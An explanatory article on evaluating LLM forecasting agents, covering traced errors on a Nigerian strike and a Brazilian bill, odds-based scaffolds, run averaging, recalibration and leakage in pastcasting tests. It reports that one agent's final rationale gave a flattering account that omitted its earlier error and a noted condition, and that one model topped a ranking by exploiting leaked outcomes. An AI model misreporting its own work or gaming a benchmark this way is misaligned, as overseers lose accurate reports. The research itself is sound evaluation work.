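A single No resolution can't show that 30% was the right probability, and a forecaster with no insight might have given the same number. The stronger forecaster's reasons are better evidence of insight, because it gave them without access to the outcome and the union did pause for a month, much as its past behaviour suggested.

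### The Brazilian bill

The second question was whether Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, would approve a bill on a national circular economy policy between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Senate had already passed the bill, but in the Chamber it was attached to a bill from 2012, along with dozens of other proposals.

The agent sensibly started with the Chamber's official pages for both bills, the source that would decide the question. It found that the package had been on the agenda repeatedly in 2025, but each time the session had ended before the deputies reached it. A news article from 11 September reported that industry groups were calling the text a "legislative monster", with more than 100 articles and fines of up to 4% of a company's revenue. Another news article reported that the finance minister considered the bill a priority.

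In turn 12, the agent found the more encouraging news that the government, the opposition and business groups had agreed on 24 September to detach the newer bill from the older one and bring it to an urgent vote. The agent reopened the official page, saw that the requests to detach it were still pending, and gave a probability of 30%.

The Chamber approved the bill on 29 October, 12 days before the UN climate summit, COP30, opened in Belém, Brazil. A group of environmentally minded members of Congress had sent the Chamber's leadership a document that listed the bill among the group's priorities for the summit.

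The agent ran 17 searches, none of which mentioned the summit. Nearly all of them combined the same few terms: the bill numbers and the Portuguese for "circular economy", "chamber", "plenary" and "vote", usually with a month or a year. Two of its seven page reads were of pages it had already opened. FutureSearch, which ran the tests, reports in *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* that the summit did not appear in any page the agent read or in its intermediate reasoning either. The agent kept checking the bill's status but never looked into why the government might suddenly want it passed.

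The stronger forecaster, which also had no access to the outcome, did make the connection. It called the summit "an exceptionally strong political catalyst" and gave Yes a 70% probability. Since the question resolved Yes, its score was (0.70 − 1)² = 0.090, while the Opus agent's was (0.30 − 1)² = 0.490.

The second run suggests that one missing search doesn't explain the difference. In that run, a broader query happened to turn up the summit, but the agent still gave only 35%, for a score of 0.423. FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* presents the second forecast as an improvement. But when the researchers ran 200 difficult questions eight times each, the Opus agent's forecasts on the same question had an average standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A gap of 5 points between two runs could easily be chance, so learning the government's motive may have made no difference.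 Liptay and colleagues think the agent gave too much weight to the long record of missed votes.

Running the agent twice and averaging wouldn't have helped much either. The average of 30% and 35% is 32.5%, which scores 0.456.

The agent also made poor use of its evidence in the first run. It listed the industry complaints among its "significant obstacles", but they were almost two weeks older than the agreement and concerned the text of the older bill. The agent's notes from turn 6 record that industry supported the newer bill, which the agreement was meant to bring to a vote. The agent also listed the pending requests to detach the bill among the obstacles, although the question could resolve Yes whether or not the bills were separated.

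### Four kinds of error

Both runs produced bad forecasts, but for different reasons. To tell the reasons apart, a reader can start with the event the agent is forecasting, then take a fact that should have changed the forecast and follow it through the trace.

1. Does the agent forecast the event that the resolution criteria describe? If not, it has misread the rules.
2. Does the fact appear in any observation? If not, the agent has missed the evidence.
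3. If it does appear there, does it survive the interim summaries and reach the final reasoning? If not, the evidence was lost on the way.
4. If it reaches the final reasoning, does it move the probability in the right direction and by a sensible amount? If not, the agent has weighed it wrongly.

| Error | ASUU strike | Brazilian bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread rules | Counted the current strike as one that began in the window (turn 5, corrected in turn 7) | None apparent |
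| Missed evidence | The union's habit of waiting after a warning strike; the Christmas closure | COP30, in the first run |
| Evidence lost on the way | The union's plan to meet before acting (in turn 9, gone by turn 13) | None apparent |
| Evidence wrongly weighed | Progress on five demands; the labour federation's ultimatum | The outdated industry complaints, in the first run; COP30, in the second |

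More searching only helps with missed evidence. The second Brazilian run had the fact that the first run lacked and still made nearly the same forecast, so an eighteenth query might not have improved the first run's forecast.

The Christmas closure and the union's planned meeting are hard to classify. The model surely knows that universities close for Christmas but didn't think of it. For the meeting, Liptay and colleagues write that the agent dropped the condition, while FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes it as a line that the agent found and did not weight. Rationales are short, so the model might have considered the meeting, decided it was a formality and left it out.

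A researcher could find out by adding the sentence about the meeting to the agent's notes and repeating the last step several times. If the forecasts fell well below 72%, the sentence had probably been lost. If they stayed near 72%, the problem was the agent's judgment.

Telling missed evidence from lost evidence also requires the observations in the trace. COP30 counts as missed evidence because FutureSearch checked the pages the agent had read and found no mention of the summit. If one of them had mentioned it, its absence from the rationale would have counted as lost evidence, and the remedy would have been better notes instead of better queries.

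### Do other agents make the same errors?

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, sorted the errors of agents that look up obscure facts on the web into five categories. Four are ways of missing evidence: badly aimed queries, stopping too early, relying on snippets without opening the page, and following an unpromising trail for too long. In the fifth, which they call observation neglect, the agent retrieves the relevant information but doesn't use it in its later reasoning.

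How common each error was depended heavily on the model. On 100 questions from the XBench-DS test, GPT-5-mini stopped too early 75 times and neglected an observation twice. MiroThinker-30B, an open model, stopped too early once and neglected an observation 18 times. Searching persistently may therefore reduce early stopping but lead an agent to neglect more observations. In this test, the more persistent MiroThinker-30B was still more accurate, with 73% of its answers correct compared with 41% for GPT-5-mini.

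On BrowseComp, a harder test, poorly targeted queries were the most frequent problem for both models, affecting 47 of 100 questions for MiroThinker-30B and 41 for GPT-5-mini. A GPT-5 judge counted these problems by reading the traces. The questions each have one correct answer, so an agent has usually finished once it finds the right page, whereas a forecaster who has found every relevant page still has to decide how much weight to give each fact.

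Current models still have trouble with that step. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave 287 questions dated 1 July 2026 to agents built on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In the traces they examined, agents sometimes matched evidence to a question by topic instead of by the exact event. In one example, the evidence was a correct production timeline from an authoritative source, but for a different coin from the one in the question. In the fourfold division this is evidence wrongly weighed, since the timeline should have counted for very little.

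Wang and colleagues looked at representative cases and don't report how often this happens. Their agents differed greatly in how much they read. Opus 5.5 opened less than one page per question on average, so its traces would contain far fewer interim summaries than the ASUU run, and more of its evidence would come directly from search results.

### What the rationale leaves out

The ASUU rationale alone gives a rather flattering picture of the run. The agent opens by explaining, with "BEFORE" in capitals, that the current strike began too early to count. It doesn't mention that it had believed the opposite eight turns earlier, and it omits a condition that was in its notes.

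For most forecasts, outsiders have no trace to compare. Both questions come from a public dataset of 1,417 questions. For nearly every question in it, FutureSearch provides a research summary of about 12,000 characters, the stronger forecaster's rationale and an explanation of the outcome. Readers can use these to judge an argument, but they can't see which searches an agent never made.

Developers read whole traces for this reason. FutureSearch's *How to Debug AI Agents by Analyzing Their Own Traces with LLMs* describes an agent that had to find the highest closing price between mid-April and November. The first dataset it found covered only October, and the agent reported that month's highest price. In another run, Opus 4.6 on a low effort setting skipped the web searches it needed and so missed rising tensions between the United States and Iran.

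Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, 2025) used language models to check long traces for hallucinations, poor tool use and forgetting. FutureSearch reports that the first model it used as a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to accept agents' claims that they had found the right answer. The developers had to check every step separately with narrow prompts, which was too expensive to do at scale.

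Opus 4.6 can review a whole trace in one session if it has examples of typical failures and instructions for testing suspected ones. Without them, it missed that the agent had looked only at October.

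## How does the agent turn evidence into a probability?

By default, after its research, an agent lists some reasons for Yes and some for No, then states a probability. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared several agents on whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The shares had closed at $297.84 the day before, so they had to rise by about 0.7%. The question resolved No.

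Three of the agents were deep-research systems, which plan long investigations and write reports. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research ran 33 searches, described strong earnings, a share buyback and a recent record high, and gave 75%. OpenAI's o3-deep-research ran 24 searches, listed five reasons for Yes and three for No, and gave 45%. An open-source system with GPT-5.4 ran 21 searches and gave 43%.

Readers can't tell from these reports how much each reason counted. The buyback may have contributed 2 percentage points to the 75% forecast, or 15. Most of the o3 report would fit a forecast of 55% just as well. If the earnings figures were wrong, nobody could work out from the report what the new forecast should be.

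That report contains one calculation, and it's wrong. The agent assumed that Apple's daily moves are symmetric with a standard deviation of about 1%, and estimated a 30–40% chance of a rise of at least 0.7%. Under a normal distribution, that chance is about 24%. The agent then called the outcome a coin toss and settled on 45%. Readers can catch the mistake only because the agent happened to state its assumptions.

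Asking the agent for explicit weights doesn't ensure a well-founded probability. Cao and colleagues also tried a scaffold that told the model to list its evidence, weight each item and combine the weights however it liked. The agent almost always started at 50% and added or subtracted points, as in 0.50 − 0.13 = 0.37. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the 50% is unjustified and is a poor starting point for most questions about whether something will happen by a deadline.

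### Base rates with a deadline

A better starting point is how often such events have happened before. Suppose a union has begun a strike in 6 of the last 24 months, a monthly rate of 25%. On 21 October, an agent has to forecast whether the union will begin one by the end of December, 2.3 months away. The chance that it gets through one month without a strike is 75%, so the chance of at least one strike in the window is

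1 − 0.75^2.3 = 48%.

If half the window then passes without a strike, 1.15 months are left, and the same formula gives 1 − 0.75^1.15 = 28%. An agent that still forecasts 48% at that point is too high, even if there has been no news, because less time remains for a strike.

This calculation assumes a constant rate, meaning that every month has the same chance of a strike, whatever happened in the months before. Real events often break that assumption. The tournament bot that spread the Supreme Court's new cases evenly over the year made this mistake. If the union always waits a few weeks after its last dispute and the universities close for Christmas, a strike may only be possible in about four of the remaining weeks. The formula then gives 23% instead of 48%.

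Scheduled events need a different approach. If a parliament will vote on 27 November, ten quiet days beforehand provide almost no evidence about the result, so the forecast shouldn't fall as they pass, but it should fall at once if the vote fails.

The rate is also uncertain. With only 24 months of history, a rate of 25% has a standard error of about 9 points, and moving the rate by that much changes the 48% to 33% or 61%. The base rate is a starting point, and evidence about the particular case should be able to move the estimate away from it quite easily.

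### Multiplying the odds

The standard rule for moving it is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor called a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | Yes) ÷ P(evidence | No).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. After multiplying the odds by each likelihood ratio, the agent converts the result back to a probability with p = odds ÷ (1 + odds).

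In the invented example of a ceasefire between Ardania and Velmark, the base probability is 20%, which is odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The agent learns that Velmark has accepted the draft agreement, and judges this twice as likely if a ceasefire is coming as if it isn't, so the factor is 2. It also reads about new shelling and assigns that a factor of 0.8. The odds become 0.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the forecast is 0.40 ÷ 1.40, or about 29%.

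Suppose the agent reads about Velmark's decision in two newspapers and counts it twice. The odds are 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.80, and the forecast rises to 44%. If both newspapers took the story from the same Reuters report, the second article added no information. An agent that counted five copies of the story would reach 86%.

The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once the outcome is fixed, one piece doesn't make another more or less likely. Copies of one report clearly fail this test, but other failures are harder to notice. Velmark's acceptance of the draft, a rise in its bond prices and a friendly speech by its president are three different facts, but they might all result from one decision.

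Multiplying the odds also keeps the probability between 0 and 1, and moves it less near either end. Evidence that doubles the odds raises 50% to 67%, but 5% only to about 10% and 95% only to about 97%. An agent that instead added 17 points for the same evidence would turn 95% into 112%.

### AuditForecast

Cao and colleagues built a scaffold around this rule, called AuditForecast. One agent works through these steps:

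1. It runs a few searches to learn the current situation, then chooses a quantitative model if one suits the question.
2. It searches for the numbers that the model needs, preferably in primary sources, and runs code to compute a base probability, p₀.
3. It looks for developments that the model leaves out. For each one, it must give evidence and explain why p₀ doesn't already include it. If two developments have the same underlying cause, it must merge them.
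4. It gives each remaining factor an odds multiplier, and computes the final forecast with code.

The agent must fill in a form with a separate field for each of these items. If no quantitative model suits the question, the agent may estimate p₀ qualitatively, but it must still state its method and assumptions.

On the Apple question, AuditForecast with GPT-5.4 ran 12 searches and produced this calculation:

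| Item | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Overnight share price | $296.71 |
| Standard deviation of a one-day move | 1.53% |
| Distance to $300 | 0.72 standard deviations |
| Base probability | 23.6% (odds of 0.308) |
| Weak stock-index futures overnight | × 0.85 |
| Repeated failures to stay above $300 | × 0.78 |
| Good earnings and a share buyback | × 1.12 |
| Final odds | 0.229 |
| Forecast | 18.6% |

A reader who disagrees with one line can change it and recalculate the forecast. The earnings and the buyback, for example, were almost three weeks old, so the share price surely reflected them already, and the base probability starts from that price. Under the scaffold's own rule, that factor probably shouldn't be included. Without it, the forecast is 17%.

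The multipliers are still judgments. When the agent forecast a baseball game between the Seattle Mariners and the St. Louis Cardinals, it started from the teams' records and gave Seattle 47%. It then multiplied the odds by 0.90 for Seattle's poor results away from home and by 1.60 for its better starting pitcher, which brought the forecast to 56%. The agent cites the pitchers' statistics and calls the advantage substantial, but never derives 1.60 from them. A multiplier of 1.3 would fit the same description and give 51%. AuditForecast therefore replaces one large judgment about the probability with several smaller ones that a reader can see and dispute.

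### How well AuditForecast did

The main test used 831 live questions that resolved in April and May 2026, all within a week of the forecast. The ordinary search agent used a standard ReAct loop with the same model. The market price is the probability implied by the prediction market at the moment of the forecast. These are the Brier scores with GPT-5.4:

| Source of questions | Number | Ordinary search agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
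| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket | 562 | 0.1342 | 0.1494 | 0.1225 |
| Kalshi | 220 | 0.1028 | 0.1060 | 0.0870 |
| FutureX | 49 | 0.1274 | – | 0.0922 |

With GPT-5.4-mini, AuditForecast also beat the ordinary agent on questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and from FutureX, a benchmark for forecasting agents. It did the same with Gemini 3 Flash on a partly different set of 709 questions. With either model, it beat the market price on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. On 142 Polymarket questions, AuditForecast with GPT-5.4 had a better Brier score than the three deep-research systems and cost less per question.

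The result on FutureX is weaker than it looks because more than half of AuditForecast's lead seems to come from about five of the 49 questions. The scores imply that these five belong to the benchmark's easiest level, where the ordinary agent did very badly.

A bigger limitation is the choice of questions. Of the 562 Polymarket questions, 369 asked whether some value would pass a threshold, and finance has had good models for share prices for decades. For questions about whether a stock would finish in a given range, the agent used the same type of model 92% of the time. That model beat the market price whether the agent took volatility from past prices, from options or from both. On Polymarket sports questions, the improvement over the ordinary agent was tiny, from 0.2538 to 0.2517. No comparable test covers wars, strikes or legislation, for which good quantitative models rarely exist.

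The base probability seems to provide most of the information on the threshold questions. It scored 0.0980 by itself, and the extra factors improved this to 0.0938. Two forecasting models that had seen a year of past values scored about 0.124. A later audit found that the agent overstated the importance of individual factors more often than it understated it.

To find out which parts of the scaffold mattered, Cao and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, again with GPT-5.4:

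| Version | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Complete AuditForecast | 0.0764 |
| Adds and subtracts percentage points instead of multiplying odds | 0.0807 |
| Weighs the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| Doesn't check whether p₀ already includes a factor | 0.0817 |
| Doesn't check whether factors share a cause | 0.0824 |

Every change made the score worse, but the test covered only 37 events. The scores of the complete version and the one that weighs factors in prose differ by a total of 0.19 across all 37. Raising a single forecast from 30% to 53% for an event that didn't happen would produce a difference that large. Each part may help, but the table doesn't establish that it does.

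In a similar comparison, the agent that chose its model first needed 11.7 searches on average, and its base probabilities scored 0.0802. The agent that searched first and then built a model from what it found needed 23.9 searches and scored 0.0882.

There is more direct evidence that the check for shared causes reduces double counting. On the events where the agent had merged related factors, it kept an average of 1.12 factors with the check and 2.62 without it. Without the check, it also moved further from the base probability and had a worse Brier score (0.104 instead of 0.088). Two stronger models then looked for factors with the same underlying driver, and both found less double counting with the check, though it still missed some cases. GPT-5.6 found a rate of 5.8% with the check and 12.7% without it, while Claude Opus 4.8 found 8.7% and 12.7%.

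The scaffold that started at 50% also did worse than AuditForecast in a larger test on 149 questions. With GPT-5.4, it scored 0.1241 on Polymarket and 0.1596 on Kalshi, while AuditForecast scored 0.1151 and 0.1462 (lower is better). Both agents filled in structured forms, so this suggests that justifying the starting probability improves forecasts more than listing weights does.

### Rating each piece of evidence alone

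An agent that reads all its evidence together can let one vivid article affect how it interprets the others. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the model each piece of evidence separately, along with the question. The model rates how strongly the evidence supports or opposes each possible answer and names its original source. A program then keeps one item per source, converts the ratings into likelihoods and combines them with a base rate using a fixed formula.

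The program measures how much an article mattered by removing it and recalculating the forecast. This is much more reliable than asking a model to explain its answer afterwards. Chen and colleagues report that their method did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than a single prompt containing all the same evidence.

Seeing each fact separately works less well for questions where facts only matter in combination. In the ceasefire example, a model needs both the date of the parliamentary vote and the five-day delay after it to work out that the ceasefire comes too late to count. A model that sees only one of these facts has no reason to favor No strongly.

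### A belief that the agent rewrites as it goes

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, takes a different approach, in which the agent states a probability throughout the research. The system is called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, or BLF. Its agent maintains a belief state with four parts:

- the current probability
- a confidence level (low, medium or high)
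- short summaries of the main evidence for and against
- open questions to investigate next

At each step, the model reads the history of the run, including the latest search result and its own earlier belief states. In a single response, it writes a new belief state, explains why its belief has changed and chooses the next action. The program then executes the action and adds the result to the history. This repeats for up to ten steps. Older search results stay in the history, so the model can still read them alongside its belief states.

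One published run concerned whether the reference website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. The question resolved No.

| Step | Probability | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | No information yet |
| 1 | 5% | Attempts to rename places usually fail |
| 2 | 65% | President Trump had signed an order, and Google Maps had changed its label |
| 3–8 | 65% | Several inconclusive searches |
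| 9 | 65% | Searches for how the site makes its maps, and learns that they are static images |
| 10 | 28% | Sites with static maps take one to three years to update |

The agent's recorded probabilities imply an odds factor for each change. The move from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds by 35, and the move from 65% to 28% multiplies them by 0.21. The first factor is so large mostly because the starting estimate was poor. The usual failure rate of renaming attempts isn't very relevant once a president has ordered the change and Google has adopted it. The final forecast had a Brier score of 0.078, compared with 0.423 if the agent had stopped at step 8.

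Despite its name, the agent doesn't apply Bayes' rule. Murphy says that the model calculates no likelihoods and that the process only resembles Bayesian updating. Murphy also cites an earlier test of 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, in which telling the models to reason explicitly in Bayesian terms made their forecasts worse.

This is hard to reconcile with AuditForecast's results, but the questions differ, and AuditForecast gets its starting point from a model and real data. A formula can't help much if the agent has to invent every number that goes into it. For questions in the news, the best current argument for explicit odds is that other people can check them. It is unclear whether they also make forecasts more accurate.

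### Does the belief state help?

Murphy tested BLF on 400 question-dates from ForecastBench, each pairing one question with a forecast date of either 26 October or 9 November 2025. They covered 355 distinct questions. In an earlier version of the paper, removing the belief state from an agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its Brier score from about 0.10 to 0.12. On the scale the paper uses, this worsened the forecasts about two-thirds as much as removing web search did.

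The current version, from September 2026, compares more models. The belief state helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but not GPT-5.4. Perhaps GPT-5.4 already keeps track of its evidence without being told to, but the experiment can't show that. Developers should test the belief state with each new model before relying on it.

The complete BLF system, which also sees market prices where they exist, had a Brier score of 0.083. The best comparable system from the public leaderboard, Cassi, scored 0.098, and a forecaster that repeated market prices and historical base rates scored 0.104. On market questions alone, BLF's lead over the market price was not statistically significant, so it's uncertain how much its research adds to the information already in the price.

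### Averaging several runs

Only one of the five runs noticed the static maps. The forecasts on that question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. When runs differ this much, averaging their forecasts is the easiest way to improve the result.

Suppose two runs give 20% and 60%. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20, while their mean forecast of 40% scores 0.16. If the event does happen, their average score is 0.40 and the mean forecast scores 0.36. In both cases, averaging the forecasts improves the score by 0.04, which is the variance of the two forecasts.

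For a larger number of runs, K, the expected gain over a single run is

s² × (1 − 1/K),

where s is the standard deviation between runs on the same question. Two runs give half of the possible gain, five give 80% and ten give 90%. This is why Alur and colleagues found a sharp improvement from one run to five and only a modest one from five to fifteen.

They measured each way of combining ten forecasts on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. The agents used OpenAI's o3.

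| Method | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| One forecast, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that can run new searches | 0.1125 |
| Mean, then statistical recalibration | 0.1076 |

Averaging the runs improves the score by 0.0042, which implies a typical standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between runs. The program does about equally well with the mean or the median.

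The agent can instead average the logarithms of the odds, which keeps the result more extreme when the runs agree. This also reduces the effect of a technical failure. If four runs give 95% and a fifth crashes and defaults to 50%, the ordinary mean falls to 86%, but the log-odds average falls only to 91%. In Murphy's tests, neither method was consistently better.

Averaging only removes errors that differ from run to run, so it could do little to improve the forecast for the Brazilian environmental bill, where both runs gave probabilities that were much too low.

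Different models may make different errors, so combining their forecasts may help. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information, into 16 comparison groups, some of which overlapped. In each group, they looked for two weaker forecasters that could match the strongest one when combined using weights learned from earlier data. They found such a pair in 11 groups, and in all 16 a pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score. Each group had about 70 possible pairs on average, so some pairs may have succeeded by luck. Adding more models to the pair did not consistently help.

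### Letting a supervisor investigate

A supervisor model can read the separate forecasts and try to do better than their average. In the table, a model that picked the forecast it rated best out of ten did no better than a random choice. A model that read all ten and wrote its own forecast did worse than the mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

The supervisor that Alur and colleagues adopted has the narrower job of investigating disagreements. After extra searches, it proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The program accepts the change only if the confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean.

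This improved the Brier score only slightly, from 0.1140 to 0.1125, about a third of the gain from averaging. The idea makes sense, since new evidence can settle a factual dispute that averaging can't. But Murphy found that a supervisor of the same type did worse than the plain mean in the other system that tried one.

### Recalibration

The largest improvement in the table, from 0.1140 to 0.1076, comes from a formula that doesn't use the question as an input. Alur and colleagues noticed that language models give probabilities too close to 50%. A model might answer 60% when the evidence supports 85%, or 95% when the outcome is already certain. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this.

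Their correction, a form of Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, or about 1.73:

log(new odds) = 1.73 × log(old odds).

The correction turns 60% into 67%, 85% into 95% and 27% into 15%, and leaves 50% unchanged. The researchers took the value of √3 from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to their own test questions. When they instead learned the correction from a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, still better than with no correction.

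An average of forecasts can need the same push away from 50% even if no single forecaster hedges. Forecasters often hold partly different information, as Peng and colleagues explain in their summary of earlier research. Suppose two agents start from 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises its forecast to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone with both should forecast 84%, but the average is only 70%. If both agents read the same article, 70% is right, and pushing it to 84% would count the article twice. The right correction depends on how much evidence the agents share, which a fixed multiplier doesn't take into account.

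How much recalibration helps also depends on the model. Murphy found no clear gain from recalibrating BLF, which mostly uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correction that suited o3 in 2025 may be too strong for a newer model that hedges less.

The separate gains can't simply be added together either. Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for the recalibrated mean and for their complete system, which also includes the supervisor. On these questions, there's no sign that the supervisor still helped after recalibration.

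Recalibration worsens forecasts that are on the wrong side of 50%. It would have moved the 72% forecast for a second Nigerian lecturers' strike to 84%, raising its Brier score from 0.52 to 0.70. It would have moved the first forecast for the Brazilian bill from 30% to 19%, raising its score from 0.49 to 0.66. Both were among the worst forecasts in their study, so they don't show that recalibration hurts forecasts on average. But recalibration could not have supplied the missing information about the union's planned meeting or the climate summit.

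## How can an agent be tested on a past date without seeing the outcome?

Many published results on forecasting agents, including the gains from averaging and recalibration, come from pastcasting, so they are only as reliable as the researchers' precautions against leakage.

Testing an agent on questions that are still open avoids leakage, but the results come slowly. Alur and colleagues had their agent forecast 250 open prediction-market questions a night for a week in August 2025. By 26 August, only 64 of the markets had closed. The agent's Brier score on those was 0.100 and the market price's was 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to establish which was better.

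Pastcasting lets researchers run much larger tests and repeat them on the same evidence. With 1,417 past questions, Liptay and colleagues can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, about the size of the improvement Alur and colleagues got by averaging ten runs.

The outcome of a past question is public, so it can reach the agent through its tools, the model's training data or the way researchers chose the questions.

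### What gets past a date filter

The easiest precaution is to tell a search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well this works on 393 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2021 and 2025:

1. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question.
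2. The researchers ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and 90 from DuckDuckGo.
3. The open model gpt-oss-120b rated each page for leakage from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means a strong hint about the outcome, and 4 means that the page gives the answer.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| --- | --- | --- |
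| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one strong hint or answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These figures are approximate. On 134 pages that two people also rated, the model agreed with them exactly 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. An agent that opens ten pages could also miss the one in a hundred that gives the answer. But agents look for the most relevant page, which would be one that reports the outcome.

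The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes/no questions from 2025, using different groups of the Google pages.

| Pages the model saw | Average number of pages | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with a strong hint or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that give the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The leaked pages cut the Brier score by more than half, while 73 clean pages hardly improved it. A researcher who didn't check for leakage could easily conclude that search makes this model a much better forecaster.

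El Lahib and colleagues chose only questions for which at least one page gave the answer, so their experiment doesn't show how much leakage inflates scores on a typical benchmark. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

Recent questions are somewhat safer, since publishers have had less time to change the pages. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

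### How later information gets into old pages

Publishers often update a page without changing its date, so a search limited to earlier dates can still return later information. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's date filter let through a missile database that had gone online in 2017, but its publisher had since added launches up to 2023. Wikipedia causes the same problem. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, it returned a rating milestone he reached in December 2024.

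A web page can also contain information from after the cutoff even if the article on it hasn't changed. For the missile question, Google returned a 2016 article beside a box of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Live price displays can also reveal later information. In a search with a July 2024 cutoff, Alur and colleagues received a company's share price from July 2025.

Some pages carry the wrong date. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A program that double-checks the date printed on each page would have accepted it.

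A search result can also reveal the outcome by not mentioning an event. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so an agent could infer that the answer was No. Deleting sentences about the outcome wouldn't prevent this leak, because the page has none.

Even a page that hasn't changed since the forecast date can be a clue to the outcome if the search engine ranks it highly because of later events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan", limiting results to before December 2018. Articles about the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, though the institute became world-famous only with the pandemic. They strongly suspect that later events influenced the ranking, but they can't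 prove it from outside the search engine.

### Screening the results

A second language model can check the search results for leaks. After their runs, Alur and colleagues gave a judge model the search results and the correct answer, and asked it whether the results implied knowledge from after the cutoff. They then checked 502 results by hand and found that the judge had caught 16 of the 25 real leaks and wrongly flagged 65 others.

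From this check, they estimate that 1.65% of all search results contained a leak, which is probably too low. The judge had flagged 16% of the hand-checked results but only 5% of the full set, so flagged results were overrepresented in the check. Of the 421 unflagged results in the check, 9 were leaks. If the same share applies to all unflagged results, the overall rate is about 3%.

Either way, the effect on their main result seems small. With OpenAI's o3, the Brier score on ForecastBench questions was 0.1159. It rose to 0.1161 when they removed everything the judge had flagged, and to 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags. Leaks that the judge missed could still have affected the score.

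The effect can be much larger with another model. On a set of prediction-market questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, apparently well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (0.1195) and o3 (0.1242). But 17% of its news queries had returned leaks, affecting 57% of the questions. Alur and colleagues concluded that it led because it was better than the other models at exploiting leaks. Leakage can therefore put the wrong model at the top of a ranking, and a low leakage rate for one model doesn't mean the rate will be low for another.

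Screening can also happen during the run. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the current version of the paper on the BLF agent, describes four layers of protection:

1. The search engine, Brave, filters pages by date.
2. Gemini 3 Flash reads the remaining results and removes any that contain later information.
3. Tools that fetch data, such as share prices, return nothing from after the forecast date.
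4. The program blocks web addresses that appear in the question or its resolution criteria, since those pages may now show the outcome.

In a later audit of 2,272 of the search results, Grok 4.1 Fast flagged 341 (15%) as containing leaks, although all had passed Brave's date filter. Gemini had already removed 320 of these. The remaining 21 made up only 1.5% of the results that reached the agent, but they were spread across 14 (18%) of the 76 questions for which it had searched the web.

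No human checked these verdicts, and both models made mistakes. Gemini removed a page about the usual weather in Dijon because it mentioned "June 2025". Grok flagged a page about Ethiopia because the title of one link was dated three days after the cutoff.

Screening can make an agent's score too low or too high. Gemini also removed 577 results that Grok labelled clean, about 30% of all the results with that label, so the agent had less evidence than it would have had in a live test. Paleka and colleagues point out the opposite risk. Suppose a newspaper reports on 13 November that a ceasefire between Ardania and Velmark, the two invented countries, is days away, and later rewrites the article to say that the talks collapsed. A careful filter removes the article, so the agent avoids a misleading report that real forecasters would have read, and its score is too high.

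### Saving the pages in advance

A more thorough remedy is to save the pages before the outcome is known. For the original version of Liptay and colleagues' benchmark, researchers captured tens of thousands of web pages for each question when they created it. The agent searches this collection through a system called RetroSearch. The saved pages don't change, which protects the collection from later edits, new related-story boxes, live prices and absences that hint at the outcome.

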